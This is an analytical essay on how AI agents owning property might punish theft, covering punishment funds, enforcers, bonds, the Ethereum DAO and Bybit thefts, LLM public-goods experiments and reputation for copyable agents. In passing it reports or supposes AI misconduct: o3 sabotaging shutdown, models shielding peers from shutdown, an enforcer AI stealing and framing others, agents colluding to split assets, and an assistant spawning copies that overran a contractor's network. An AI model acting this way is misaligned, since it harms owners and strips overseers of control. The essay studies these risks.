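Owners could pay into a fund for punishment before anyone steals anything. *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* (Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues, 2010) calls this pool punishment and compares it with peer punishment, where individuals punish offenders at their own expense. Under peer punishment, nobody can spot second-order free-riders, who leave the punishing to others, as long as everyone behaves, because there is nobody to punish. With a fund, they can be spotted immediately because its records show who hasn't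 paid.

If the fund also fines owners that don't pay, paying can become the selfish choice. In the fifty-owner example, dues of 2 each cover the cost of 100, and a fine of 3 for not paying is enough to make every owner contribute if the fund can collect it.

In Sigmund and colleagues' model, players tend to copy whoever is doing well. They end up with a common fund if it punishes players who don't pay into it, and otherwise with peer punishment. Zhang and colleagues tested this with human players, who moved towards the fund only when it punished non-contributors.

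A fund costs money even in years without a theft, and an owner that can move its business out of the fund's reach can avoid the dues and still benefit when the fund stops a thief. The power to fine is a more serious worry, because an organisation that can make fifty AI firms pay for protection can probably make them pay for other things. It could also charge the pension fund more than the firms, since the pension fund is less able to resist. The model shows how owners might come to support a fund with this power, but not how they would keep it from becoming a protection racket.

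### Hired specialists

Owners might instead hire an agent whose job is to punish. In *Sustaining Cooperation*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky model enforcers who, like everyone else, do their job only if they benefit from it. Ordinary members of the group, called producers, give something up when they cooperate. Enforcers can hurt a producer who doesn't cooperate, but they also give something up to do so. They live off the producers' cooperation, for instance through a tax on output. If an enforcer lets an offender go, all the producers stop cooperating and the enforcer loses its income.

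The most an enforcer will spend on a punishment is therefore what its future income is worth to it. If it receives *w* each period and has a discount factor *d*, that is

*w* × *d*/(1 − *d*).

With a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, *d*/(1 − *d*) is 20, so an enforcer that receives 5 a year will spend up to 100 on punishing a thief. The fifty owners can fund this by paying 0.1 each a year. An enforcer that expects its developer to retire it soon might have a yearly discount factor *d* of 0.5, and would then need 100 a year to spend as much.

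Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that when enforcers are effective enough, producers should not add to the punishment by cooperating less after an offence. Cooperating less would hurt the offender but also reduce the income that makes enforcers willing to act. When enforcers are less effective, the best arrangement combines them with community measures, such as refusing to deal with the offender.

This arrangement is also more robust to mistakes. If the whole community stops cooperating after a single offence, one accident can ruin everyone. With enforcers, cooperation collapses only if a producer offends and an enforcer then fails to respond. If each kind of accident happens independently 1 per cent of the time, the chance of collapse is one in 10,000 instead of one in a hundred.

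But it is doubtful that owners would carry out the threat that keeps enforcers working. If an enforcer let one thief go, fifty firms would have to stop trading with one another at great cost to themselves, and they might well forgive the enforcer instead. Acemoglu and Wolitzky cite earlier work that raises this objection to similar threats, and suggest that a more realistic system would be a hierarchy in which senior enforcers punish junior ones and cooperation breaks down only if enforcement fails at every level. The owners would still need a way to discipline the most senior enforcers.

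### When the enforcer steals

An agent strong enough to defeat thieves is usually strong enough to steal. Acemoglu and Wolitzky think the threat of lost income can also deter an enforcer from stealing, if people would notice the theft as easily as they would notice it neglecting its duties. An AI enforcer might be able to make theft harder to notice than neglect. It would need access to the owners' systems to investigate crimes, and could use that access to take money and frame somebody else.

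The enforcer also gains much more by taking the fifty assets it guards, which are worth 5,000, than by letting a thief go, which saves it 100. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, it would need an income of 250 a year to prefer its job to taking everything, and 250 is all that the fifty assets bring in.

The owners can pay the enforcer less if someone else is likely to stop it from taking everything. If such an attempt would fail 98 times in 100, it is worth only 100 on average, and an income of a little over 5 a year is again enough. But other agents must then be willing to fight the strongest agent in the market, and each would prefer that another did it. Several enforcers of similar strength could check one another, unless they agreed to divide the assets among themselves.

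### Bounties and bonds

If there is a bounty of 110 for stopping the thief, an agent that can do it for 100 makes a profit of 10, so it has a reason to act even if it doesn't care about anyone's security. The owners still have to raise the 110, unless the reward can come out of the stolen property. Bounty hunters will also prefer thieves who are easy to catch, and several may each spend 100 chasing a single reward. An AI agent could even have a copy of itself rob the pension fund and then turn the copy in for the reward.

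With a bond, each owner deposits money in advance and forfeits it for breaking the rules. A bond of 50 makes a theft worth 40 unprofitable, and nobody has to chase the thief to collect the penalty. This might suit AI agents, which can't go to prison. But a bond of 50 won't deter a theft worth 500, and an owner whose only asset is worth 100 couldn't afford a bond that would. If the deposit earns no interest, even a bond of 50 costs an owner 2.5 a year, half the income from its asset.

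Whoever holds the fifty deposits must decide which owners have broken the rules, and may be tempted to steal the 2,500 of other people's money. A program with fixed conditions could hold the deposits instead, which would remove that temptation, but it would have to distinguish a theft from an ordinary payment.

### Two thefts of ether

People have already faced these problems with digital property. Ethereum is a public ledger that many computers maintain. It records who owns its currency, ether, and runs programs that hold ether and pay it out under fixed rules. Its users reversed a large theft in 2016 but let another stand in 2025. People made both decisions, and the property belonged to people and their companies, so the cases are little direct evidence of how AI agents would behave.

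The 2016 theft was from The DAO, an investment fund run through a program on Ethereum. DuPont (2017), in *Experiments in Algorithmic Governance*, estimates that 10,000 to 20,000 people put in 11,994,261 ether, about 14 per cent of all ether. On 17 June an attacker exploited a flaw that let them withdraw money repeatedly before the program updated their balance. They took 3,689,577 ether, about 30 per cent of the fund and a little over 4 per cent of all ether. Manzano Kharman and Smyth (2024) report that the fund raised 150 million dollars and the attacker took 50 million, while DuPont values the whole fund at about 250 million.

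A built-in delay kept the attacker from spending the ether immediately. Leading developers asked the exchanges to stop trading, since the attacker might have sold the ether there. Some resisted at first because they feared panic and damage to their reputations, but the major exchanges eventually agreed. The initial resistance is roughly what Olson's theory predicts, since an exchange that stopped trading would bear the harm itself while every holder of ether benefited.

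The developers then proposed a "hard fork", a change to Ethereum's software that would move the fund's ether, including what the attacker had taken, to a new account. Investors could withdraw 1 ether from that account for every 100 DAO tokens they held. Some users objected that the program's code was the law and that the attacker had only used it. Someone claiming to be the attacker made the same argument in a letter.

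In *To fork or not to fork*, a post on the Ethereum Foundation's blog, Wilcke (2016) wrote that no single organisation could decide whether to fork. Holders of ether would vote in proportion to their holdings, and the result would set the default option in Geth, one of the main programs for running Ethereum. Geth's users could still choose the other option. Ethereum's founder, Vitalik Buterin, reported in *Notes on Blockchain Governance* (2017) that turnout was only 4.5 per cent.

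The fork took place on 20 July and moved about 12 million ether. *Hard Fork Completed* (Buterin, 2016) reported that about 85 per cent of miners, who ran the computers that added new entries to the ledger, had adopted it. Investors had withdrawn about 4.5 million ether by then. In *Onward from the Hard Fork* (2016), published six days later, Buterin committed the Foundation's resources to the new version of the ledger. A minority of miners continued the old version, which became known as Ethereum Classic and still included the attacker's withdrawals.

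The refunds came from the recovered ether, so other holders didn't pay for them. Developers had to write the new software and miners had to install it. Everyone who had valued Ethereum because nobody could rewrite its ledger lost that assurance, including people who had never invested in The DAO.

Each miner, however, gave up little by going along with the fork. IEEE Spectrum's *Ethereum Blockchain Forks to Return Stolen Funds* reported soon afterwards that none of the major exchanges was trading coins from the old version, so a miner that stayed on it was producing coins with little or no value. Buterin's essay treats such decisions as coordination problems, in which people do best by doing what everyone else does. The fifty owners are in a harder position, because an owner that expects the others to punish the thief does best by not taking part.

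The fork also had the political clout of Buterin and the Foundation behind it, according to DuPont. Buterin had been one of The DAO's "curators", prominent figures who lent the project their reputations. In the essay, he writes that ownership of ether is very unequal and that small holders have almost no incentive to vote carefully, because a single vote is so unlikely to change the result. *Voting-Bloc Entropy* (2025) finds that a few of the largest holders commonly determine the outcome of votes in organisations like The DAO. *A Review of DAO Governance* (2025) points out that these holders' interests may differ from those of smaller ones. So even when punishment takes little money or effort from anyone, the largest owners may still choose what to punish.

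On 21 February 2025, attackers stole about 1.5 billion dollars in ether from the exchange Bybit. According to Trail of Bits' *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025), they seem to have compromised the devices of several people who had to approve transfers, and to have shown them false information that made the transfer look routine. DL News' *Bybit’s $1.5bn loss rekindles Ethereum blockchain rollback chatter, critics say unlikely* put the loss at more than 401,000 ether. That was 0.33 per cent of all ether, according to a comparison that Benzinga reported, so it was less than a tenth of the share stolen from The DAO, although it was worth far more in dollars.

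Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, suggested that it might be better to leave a reversal to a community vote. But Sherwood News' *Massive Bybit hack spurs cold wallet worries and Ethereum rollback debate* reported that Tim Beiko, one of Ethereum's core developers, called a reversal "technically intractable". Without new software to adopt, holders and operators had nothing to decide on, and Bybit bore the loss.

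Reversing this theft would have harmed bystanders much more than reversing the 2016 theft did. In 2016 the stolen ether was stuck in an account, so the developers could move it without undoing anyone else's transactions. Blockworks' *The Ethereum ‘rollback’ idea was a joke* explains that a true rollback in 2025 would have undone every transaction since the theft. Beiko added in U.Today's *Beiko: We Cannot Roll Back Ethereum* (2025) that nothing in Ethereum's rules distinguished the theft from a legitimate transaction. A program that held the thief's bond would have had the same difficulty telling them apart.

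The refusal fits Olson's theory, since the cost of enforcement had gone up and the benefit to the group had gone down. But attitudes had also changed. The Defiant's *Ethereans Reject DAO-Style Hard Fork* describes an online poll, taken about three years after the 2016 fork, that asked how much ether would have to be at stake to justify another. Of almost 14,600 respondents, 63 per cent said that another such fork was never acceptable. They risked nothing by answering, though, and might feel differently after losing their own money.

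According to Blockworks, no serious person in the Ethereum community wanted a rollback after the Bybit theft. But Arthur Hayes, a co-founder of the BitMEX exchange who described himself as a very large holder of ether, said he would support one if the community wanted it. Benzinga quotes a commentator who thought a larger theft might have raised different considerations. If so, whether victims get help depends partly on how much of everyone's wealth was stolen, and the retired teachers' pension fund may be too small to get help.

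## What language-model agents do when punishing is costly

Researchers have put AI agents in a position like that of Ethereum's users by having them play small games in which they can pay to punish one another. The agents run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Most of the games are versions of the public goods game, in which each player receives some tokens and decides how many to put into a common pot. The pot is then multiplied by some factor, and the players share it equally. Each player does best by contributing nothing, even though the group does best if everyone contributes everything.

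### Does the power to punish help?

In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven agents, all running on the same model, played 15 rounds of a game. In each round, an agent received 20 tokens for the pot, which was multiplied by 1.6. It also chose between a group whose members could punish and reward one another and a group whose members couldn't. Agents had another 20 tokens for punishing and rewarding, and could keep whatever they didn't spend. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient 1 token, and each token spent on punishment took 3 from the target.

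If all seven agents are in the same group, one that contributes nothing gains about 15 tokens. The other six can cancel that gain by spending one token each on punishment. But each of the six would save a token by leaving the punishment to the others, which is second-order free-riding.

| Players | Average contribution, out of 20 | Punishments per reward | Estimated tokens spent on punishment, per agent per round |
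|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 18.3 | 1.66 | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0.06 | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0.05 | 0.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0.00 | almost 0 |
| o3-mini (medium effort) | 11.1 | 0.71 | 1.3 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 0.60 | 0.9 |

The human figures come from the 2006 experiment that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues based theirs on. They conclude that the models preferred rewards, whereas people relied mainly on punishment. The ratio is a poor guide to how much the agents punished, but their payoffs allow a rough estimate. A reward moves a token from one agent to another, but a punishment destroys 4 tokens, 1 from the punisher and 3 from the target. If agents contribute *c* on average and nobody punishes, each ends the round with 40 + 0.6*c* tokens. The last column shows how far their actual payoff fell below that figure, divided by 4.

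By this estimate, the Llama agents spent slightly more on punishment than the o1-mini agents did. The Llama agents' ratio is low because they also gave so many rewards, perhaps 18 tokens' worth per agent per round. GPT-4o is the only one of these models that hardly punished, even though its agents contributed fewer than 15 tokens nearly half the time.

The o1 and o3 reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, contributed less than the other models. Agents running o1-mini gave 5 tokens or fewer in 69 per cent of cases, often explaining that this maximised their own payoff. But the experiments date from early 2025, several generations of models ago, and two of the reasoning models had only one run each.

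Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, found that the option to punish could even make agents contribute less. Groups of four agents played ten rounds, using six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an older family of small open models. The option to punish lowered contributions in the final round at every model size, by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens. In comparable experiments with people, it raised them by about 12 tokens, from 3 to 15 out of 20.

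The agents often punished the wrong players. In three of the six model sizes, agents that contributed more received more punishment. People sometimes punish generous players too, and one explanation is revenge for earlier punishment. Teo found no sign of revenge among the agents, since the punishment an agent received in one round was almost unrelated to the punishment it gave in the next. The largest model did punish low contributors, but its contributions still fell slightly. Teo warns that the choice of targets varied a lot with model size and prompt wording. The software also counted any answer it couldn't read as zero punishment, so the true amount may have been higher.

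More recent experiments suggest the opposite. *Bias Cascade* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight models would reproduce the results of 30 classic experiments on people. In the punishment experiment, four agents played five rounds. By the last round, agents that could punish were contributing about 35 percentage points more of their tokens than agents that couldn't. Contributions were higher in 36 of 40 comparisons and the same in the other four. The option to reward, tested in a somewhat larger and longer game, was less reliable. It raised contributions in 29 of 40 comparisons and lowered them in ten.

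In a run that Zheng and colleagues describe in detail, contributions without punishment fell from 46 per cent to zero. With punishment, they rose to 56 per cent in the second round and stayed there, and the agents didn't need to punish again after the initial punishment. If AI owners behaved like this, they would have little need to punish once a few of them had shown they were willing to.

Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained a model to work in teams by rewarding every member for the team's result, and tested it at ten stages of training. As training progressed, average contributions in a public goods game without punishment peaked at 81 per cent, fell to 31 per cent and then recovered to about half. With punishment, they stayed between 94 and 97 per cent throughout. Contributions that high leave hardly anyone to punish, so the result mainly shows how agents respond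 to the threat of punishment, not whether they would pay to punish others.

### Agents that write their own rules

The agents in these games could punish because the researchers gave them that power. Agents that owned property would have to set up a system of punishment themselves, or at least agree to one. In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game, agents could choose a group with punishments and rewards, though joining it didn't commit them to punishing anyone. The Llama agents chose that group more than 99 per cent of the time, and the o1-mini agents only 28 per cent.

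In *Internal vs. External*, Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026) had six agents running on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, play three games. Every ten turns, the agents could propose rules and vote on them. Niranjani and colleagues report that in 30 runs no agent proposed a rule requiring players to pay to punish others. A separate computer search, which tested many sets of rules and kept the most successful, found such a rule for the public goods game. It required agents to contribute all 10 of their tokens and spend 1 token punishing anyone who gave less. Groups with this rule scored 0.47 on a measure that combined output, survival and harm, compared with 0.38 for groups that wrote their own rules.

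Niranjani and colleagues think a self-governing group is reluctant to impose sanctions on its own members. But one of the rules they quote from the agents' deliberations is a 5 per cent penalty for contributing too little. So the agents did want penalties, but didn't ask anyone to spend tokens imposing them. They also had good reason not to spend tokens this way, because every ten rounds an overseer removed the poorest player, and an agent that paid to punish others risked falling behind the ones that didn't.

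The rule from the computer search worked badly when the game changed. Niranjani and colleagues made the pot shrink by a quarter instead of growing, so contributing made the group poorer. The rule still required agents to contribute everything and punish anyone who refused. Groups under this rule scored 0.48, worse than groups that wrote their own rules (0.54) and groups with no rules (0.51). AI owners could do similar damage if they kept enforcing a rule mechanically after the market had changed.

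### A market with cheats

Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, simulated a market closer to the fifty firms. Eighteen traders, all running on DeepSeek-V3, each produced one of three goods and needed the other two, so they had to barter. A trader could also cheat by taking the other side's goods and delivering nothing. Producing a unit reduced a trader's utility by 1 point, and consuming a unit of a good it needed added 3. Ng and Shen told each trader in its prompt that it had no obligation to cooperate and that its only goal was to maximise its own utility.

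The market ran for 200 rounds. Ng and Shen added four programs that always cheated at round 51, four more at round 101 and another eight at round 151. They compared eight arrangements. The table shows the average honest trader's total utility over the rounds.

| Arrangement | How it works | Rounds 1–50, no added cheats | Rounds 151–200, 16 added cheats | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | A neutral program can carry out the exchange | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
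| Network rewiring | Traders can drop partners and look for new ones | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Governance | An outside regulator fines and suspends offenders | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| Communication only | Traders can talk and warn one another | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracts | Traders can agree on a penalty for breach | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Reputation | Everyone sees a score based on past trades | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
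| Complaints | Traders can pay to bring a case to an adjudicator | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Costly sanctions | Traders can spend 1 point to take 3 from anyone | 189 | 160 | 685 |

The market with costly sanctions came last, but its results don't fit Ng and Shen's explanation that self-interested traders left the punishing to others. If nobody had used the sanctions, this market should have done about as well as the one with communication only. Instead it was far behind in the first 50 rounds, at 189 against 318, before Ng and Shen had added any cheats. The gap hardly changed as they added cheats, at 129, 135, 137 and 123 in the four periods of 50 rounds.

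The traders may have punished too much rather than too little. A sanction against an honest trader destroys 4 points, 1 from the punisher and 3 from the target. The early gap works out at about 2.6 points per trader per round. Sanctions alone would explain it if each trader spent about 0.65 points a round on them, or roughly 12 points across the whole market. Some of this punishment could have been justified, since the original traders could also cheat one another. Fear of punishment may also have made them trade less, or the extra option may have distracted them. A count of the sanctions would help settle the matter, but Ng and Shen don't give one.

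The complaints system raises the same doubt. Ng and Shen say that the filing fee discouraged traders from using it, but the market with this system was also far behind the communication-only market from the start. If traders ignored the system, it shouldn't have reduced their utility by a third.

Each arrangement had only one run, so chance could explain some of the differences. In later tests of mediation, Ng and Shen replaced the simple cheats with language-model agents instructed to sabotage the market. The first version of these agents raised honest traders' utility by 14 per cent. Ng and Shen suggest that it added to the supply of trading partners, but the result could also be noise. The shortfall under costly sanctions was larger, at 43 per cent, so it is less likely to be due to chance, though its cause is unclear.

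Mediation did best partly because neither trader can cheat if both use the mediator, so nobody has to pay to punish anyone. Traders used it for 58 per cent of their exchanges. It would not have helped the pension fund, though, because the thief never offered the fund a trade. The mediator was also part of the simulation's software, so no trader could bribe it or break into it.

The most effective saboteurs reduced utility under mediation by 13 per cent. They sent messages that mentioned a real trade and then hinted at a bad motive behind it, such as a partner saving its best prices for someone else. Traders could confirm that the trade had happened, but they couldn't check the motive. In rounds 51 to 100, honest traders made 1,367 exchanges with one another, compared with 1,912 when they faced only the simple cheats. If AI agents that owned property punished one another because of messages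 like these, a thief could get them to attack its rivals.

### A bystander with nobody else to rely on

Models punish far more readily in games with a single bystander. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared 4,068 agents with about a thousand people. Each participant watched one player divide 30 points with another, and could then reduce the divider's earnings to zero by giving up between 0 and 9 of their own 10 points. The game was anonymous and the players never met again, so the punisher had nothing to gain. All four models punished more often than people did. The odds of punishing were about 12 times as high for o3-mini as for people, and about 45 times as high for DeepSeek-R1.

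This is the best evidence that AI agents might pay to protect a stranger, but the models were poor judges of when to do it. People punished more as the split became more unfair and less as the price went up. The models' rate of punishment jumped as soon as the split moved from 15–15 to 16–14 and then stayed high, and they responded less to the price than people did. At the highest price, punishing a 16–14 split destroys 25 points over a 1-point shortfall from an equal share, and the victim gets nothing. If enforcers in a market behaved this way, honest owners could lose more to punishment than to theft.

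The reasoning models in this study took more account of how many points they would lose by punishing than the other two did. GPT-3.5, the oldest, punished more often when it would lose more points, so it can hardly have treated the loss as a reason not to punish. Liu and colleagues also asked participants to rate their emotions before deciding. Without that question, both people and models punished less.

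In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, Cross, Haber and Yamins (2025) repeated a human experiment with GPT-4o agents. One player keeps all of a $10 endowment instead of sharing it, and a bystander can pay $2 to take $6 from that player. At first every agent punished. Cross and colleagues then gave the agents different backgrounds and personalities, because people in the original experiment had varied in their choices. After that, 64.8 per cent punished if a future partner would find out, and 48.9 per cent if nobody would. Future partners sent more money to agents that had punished, so an agent that punished in public could earn back the $2. But agents still punished in private about three-quarters as often as in public.

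GPT-4o is also the model that hardly punished anyone in the game with seven agents. The two games differ partly because a player who shares nothing has behaved worse than one who contributes 12 tokens out of 20, and because the seven agents could reward good behaviour instead of punishing bad behaviour. But the most important difference for the fifty firms is that the bystander in these experiments acts alone, so it can't leave the punishing to anyone else.

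### Reporting and volunteering

An agent that won't pay to punish a crime might at least report it to someone who will. Zarov and colleagues tested this with fictional scenarios. In one, the agents could take control from a human committee. In a second, other agents pressed them to join a cyberattack. No agent took control or joined the attack at any stage of training.

Reporting, however, declined during training. Early on, at least one agent raised a concern with an independent inspector in every run of the takeover scenario, and an agent reported the planned cyberattack in 77 per cent of runs. Later these figures fell to at most 7 per cent and 3 per cent. In a third scenario, about a falsified safety report, reporting fell from 68 per cent to below 40 per cent before recovering. Zarov and colleagues suggest that reporting declined because the training never rewarded agents for reporting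 to outsiders, though they didn't test this explanation. The agents kept obeying the rules themselves but became much less likely to help enforce them, so good behaviour by AI owners would be weak evidence that they'd police one another.

Another scenario resembles owners drawing lots to decide who punishes a thief. Two members of an underwater crew of eight had to leave, and apparently die, so that the air would last for the other six. The crew could draw lots, but the result wasn't binding. Between 61 and 77 per cent of the agents that lost the draw complied, depending on the stage of training. Enough agents left in time in every run before the last stage. In two of the 30 runs at that stage, most of the agents that lost the draw refused to go, nobody else volunteered and the air ran out.

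Volunteering required an extreme sacrifice, and an owner that only had to spend 100 to save 104 might comply more often. But the scenario still shows the weakness of a lottery that nobody enforces. One agent that lost the draw offered to leave if the group thought it should. The group left the decision to the agent, and it was still aboard at the end. Owners would need to make the draw binding, perhaps with a deposit that the loser forfeits by refusing.

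*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026) found that models sometimes shield other models from shutdown, which is a further difficulty if the punishment is to shut an offender down.

### From tokens to property

None of these agents owned anything. Their tokens disappeared when the game ended, so paying to punish only lowered their scores. The games also left out some of the costs of enforcement. The agents didn't have to investigate, because they knew exactly who had contributed what. In Teo's experiment and in Ng and Shen's market, the targets never learned who had punished them. A thief that had taken a pension fund's servers might well find out who had punished it, and could use the servers to retaliate.

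Owning actual property could also make agents more willing to punish. The bystanders in Liu and colleagues' experiment had no stake in the outcome, but an owner that might be the next victim would have one. An owner also expects to be in the market for years, while most of these games lasted fifteen rounds or fewer. No experiment has varied these differences separately, so it is hard to say which matters most.

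The agents' behaviour also depended heavily on their instructions. A question about emotions made them punish more, and giving a set of personalities to a model that had always punished made it do so only about half the time in private. An AI that owned property would also have training and instructions from somebody, so experiments that show what a particular model does under particular instructions are useful to a developer or a regulator, though they can't show what AI owners in general would do.

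A better test would let agents keep their earnings for months and spend them on their own computing time. It would include several models, a thief that could fight back, and uncertainty about who the thief was. Even then, the result would depend on what behavior developers chose to train. Each developer would prefer the others to build the enforcers, because agents that pay to punish thieves earn less.

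## When reputation deters a defector

Refusing to deal with a thief, or exclusion, is often cheaper than suing it or disabling its servers. If the forty-nine firms can buy what the thief sells elsewhere, each gives up little by refusing, while the thief loses all its customers at once. An agent that expects exclusion and needs the trade may therefore leave the pension fund alone without anyone having to punish it.

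### Why repeated dealing can make honesty pay

Suppose two firms trade once each period, and each can deliver what it promised or cheat. Each earns 2 if both are honest and 1 if both cheat. A firm that cheats an honest partner earns 3 and leaves the partner with nothing. If they trade only once, this is a prisoner's dilemma, and both cheat.

Now suppose they expect to trade for ever, and each will cheat for good once the other has cheated. With a discount factor of *d*, honesty is worth 2/(1 − *d*). Cheating brings 3 now and 1 in every later period, which is worth 3 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Honesty is at least as good when

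*d* ≥ (3 − 2)/(3 − 1) = 1/2.

A firm that cheats gains 1 today and loses 1 in every later period, so the threat of those losses deters it only if it values a payoff next period at least half as much as the same payoff today. Both firms cheating forever is also an equilibrium, however patient they are.

The chance of meeting again matters as much as patience. If a firm values the next period at 0.95 but has only an even chance of keeping the same partner each time, its effective discount factor is 0.475 and it will cheat. In a market of fifty firms that pair up at random, a cheat meets any particular victim about once in forty-nine periods. At a discount factor of 0.95, losing 1 at each of those meetings adds up to a discounted loss of about 0.4, which is less than the 1 the cheat gained. The victim can't deter cheating alone, so firms that lost nothing have to punish the cheat too.

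### Exclusion by a whole community

*Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) shows how a community can deter cheating even though its members keep changing partners. In one version of the model, traders know only what has happened to them. A trader who is cheated starts cheating everyone else, the new victims do the same, and eventually the original cheat can't find an honest partner. Fear of this can keep everyone honest, but the punishment also hurts innocent traders.

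In the other version, each trader carries a label, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, and the community revises it by a fixed rule. If traders are patient enough, labels can sustain any outcome that benefits everyone. Labels can also deter second-order free-riding, because a firm that keeps buying from the thief can lose its own good label.

Image scoring, the simplest rule for revising labels, is too crude because it gives a good label to anyone who cooperates and a bad one to anyone who doesn't. A firm that turned the thief away would then get a bad label. As Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, richer rules also take the other party's reputation into account, so they can distinguish a justified refusal from an unjustified one.

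Wei and colleagues modelled cooperation in groups, where one partner may have a bad reputation and the others good ones. In their three-player games, 128 combinations of rule and behaviour kept cooperation stable even when it created very little value. Under all of them, a player with a good reputation helps if both partners have good reputations but not if exactly one has a bad one, so the partner with the good reputation also loses the benefit. In 12 of the 128, cooperation could also stay low because, once too many players had bad reputations, almost none could regain a good one.

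Suppose trade is worth 1 a period to the thief, and everyone will refuse to deal with it from the period after the theft. With a discount factor of 0.95, the thief loses 0.95/(1 − 0.95) = 19 from exclusion, so exclusion won't deter a theft worth more than 19. If the community identifies the thief only half the time, the expected loss falls to 9.5, and exclusion won't deter a theft worth more than that.

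| Discount factor | Largest theft deterred if the thief is always identified | If identified half the time | If identified one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 4.5 | 0.9 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 9.5 | 1.9 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 49.5 | 9.9 |

The table assumes the thief keeps what it stole. If identifying the thief also means getting the property back, the limit at even odds returns to 19, because the thief then profits only when it escapes. But recovering property usually takes a court or force, which exclusion alone doesn't provide.

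The table also assumes that everybody takes part. If ten firms keep trading with the thief and can absorb all its business, the thief may lose nothing. The firms might even get a discount, since the thief has few other customers.

### Small breaches and large seizures

Reputation is good at preventing small, frequent breaches. A firm that overcharges a customer by 1 gains little, and at a discount factor of 0.95 the risk of exclusion outweighs that gain even if only one such breach in ten is discovered. But certain exclusion would deter a theft worth 100 only if the thief's discount factor were above 0.99.

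This limit exists because exclusion can't take more from a firm than its future trade is worth. A small firm that robs a pension fund worth more than the firm itself can come out ahead even if nobody ever deals with it again. It could shut down its business and live on the stolen money.

A long record of honesty is also weak evidence about how an agent would behave when a large theft became possible. An agent waiting for such a chance would pay its bills on time for years, because it needs a good reputation to get access to other people's servers. An honest agent would do the same, so their records would look alike until the theft.

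Exclusion also works only if other agents remain who can enforce it. Salib and Goldstein point out that if a party cheated on a treaty and won, no court would be left to hear the complaint. The same problem applies to reputation. If a thief seized nearly all the computing power in the market, the remaining firms might need the thief more than it needed them, in which case refusing to deal with it would mainly hurt those firms. Reputation is therefore least useful against an attempted takeover, the case Sekatskaya has in mind, and the other agents would have to use force.

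### New names, copies and updates

So far we have considered a thief that keeps its name. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) examines what happens when people can easily get new names, as they often can on the internet. A cheat can then drop its bad name and come back as a newcomer. The community can still cooperate a good deal if newcomers have to accept poor treatment from established members until they have earned a reputation.

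Suppose trade is worth 1 a period, the discount factor is 0.95, and newcomers earn nothing for their first six periods. A thief who starts again as a newcomer then loses about 5, which is enough to deter a theft worth 5 but not one worth 19. Every honest newcomer loses about the same amount. A longer period without earnings would deter larger thefts but also keep out more honest firms.

Friedman and Resnick prove that no kinder arrangement does significantly better in their model, which has many players who live for a limited time, can change their identities and occasionally make mistakes. The mistakes matter because a newcomer might be an honest trader who got a bad name by accident. Friedman and Resnick also consider issuing each person a single pseudonym that they can't replace, and charging an entry fee, which lets members trust newcomers at once but shuts out those who can't afford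 it.

Giving each person a single pseudonym requires being able to count people. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes how hard this would be with AI agents. In its opening story, an AI assistant offers to speed up its user's home internet, and the user accepts. The assistant launches seventeen copies of itself, which consult models from other companies and recruit a cluster of small, cheap ones. Three months later, FBI agents arrive because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. By then the small models no longer exist, and nobody claims the agent that approved the change.

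When an AI agent has copies, it is unclear which of them to exclude. Arbel and colleagues compare the copies to identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Betty cheats and Anna gets the blame, punishing Anna won't stop Betty unless Betty cares about Anna. But if each twin is content as long as either of them prospers, one can take the blame while the other keeps the money, so only punishing both will deter them. Whom to punish therefore depends on what the agents want, which outsiders usually can't see.

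There is a little evidence on how models regard their copies. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by the research group Palisade, in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more when the researchers told them in the prompt that the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues take this to suggest that some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. But the researchers also told the models that they would never run again, so the prompt may have increased resistance just by drawing attention to the shutdown.

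Updates also weaken reputation. A record of past conduct is useful because it helps predict future conduct, but new weights or instructions can change an agent's behaviour overnight. An agent with a good reputation may then be, in effect, a different agent from the one that earned it. A thief could also claim, perhaps truthfully, that an update had fixed whatever made it steal.

If one company runs ten of the fifty firms, those ten can also vouch for one another, and the nine that stole nothing can keep supplying the tenth. Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs some rights that would make these problems worse. They oppose a right to reproduce without oversight, because copies that coordinate could undo the incentives to keep the peace, and they oppose a comprehensive right to privacy.

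### Tying a name to a pool of assets

Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the "A-corp", to deal with the identity problem. AIs would run it, and humans listed on a public register would own it. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Its AI manager would hold a secret digital key and could issue limited permissions to other agents, for instance to spend up to $100. A bank or supplier would check the permission against the register within a fraction of a second, without needing to know which copy it was dealing with.

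An A-corp would be responsible for anything an agent did with its permission, and it couldn't defend itself by arguing that a junior agent had exceeded its authority. Its manager would therefore have good reason to give wide powers only to agents that shared its goals, since other agents might spend the money on something else or break the law and leave the A-corp to pay. Managers would make mistakes, but A-corps whose agents worked against one another would run out of money. Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving A-corps to behave like single agents with coherent goals, without anyone having to settle what an AI agent is.

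This would help a good deal with ordinary trade. The reputation would belong to the A-corp, which lasts and has assets to lose, and changing the model inside it wouldn't erase its record. If two copies shared an A-corp, a fine would hurt both, which solves the problem of the twins who look after each other.

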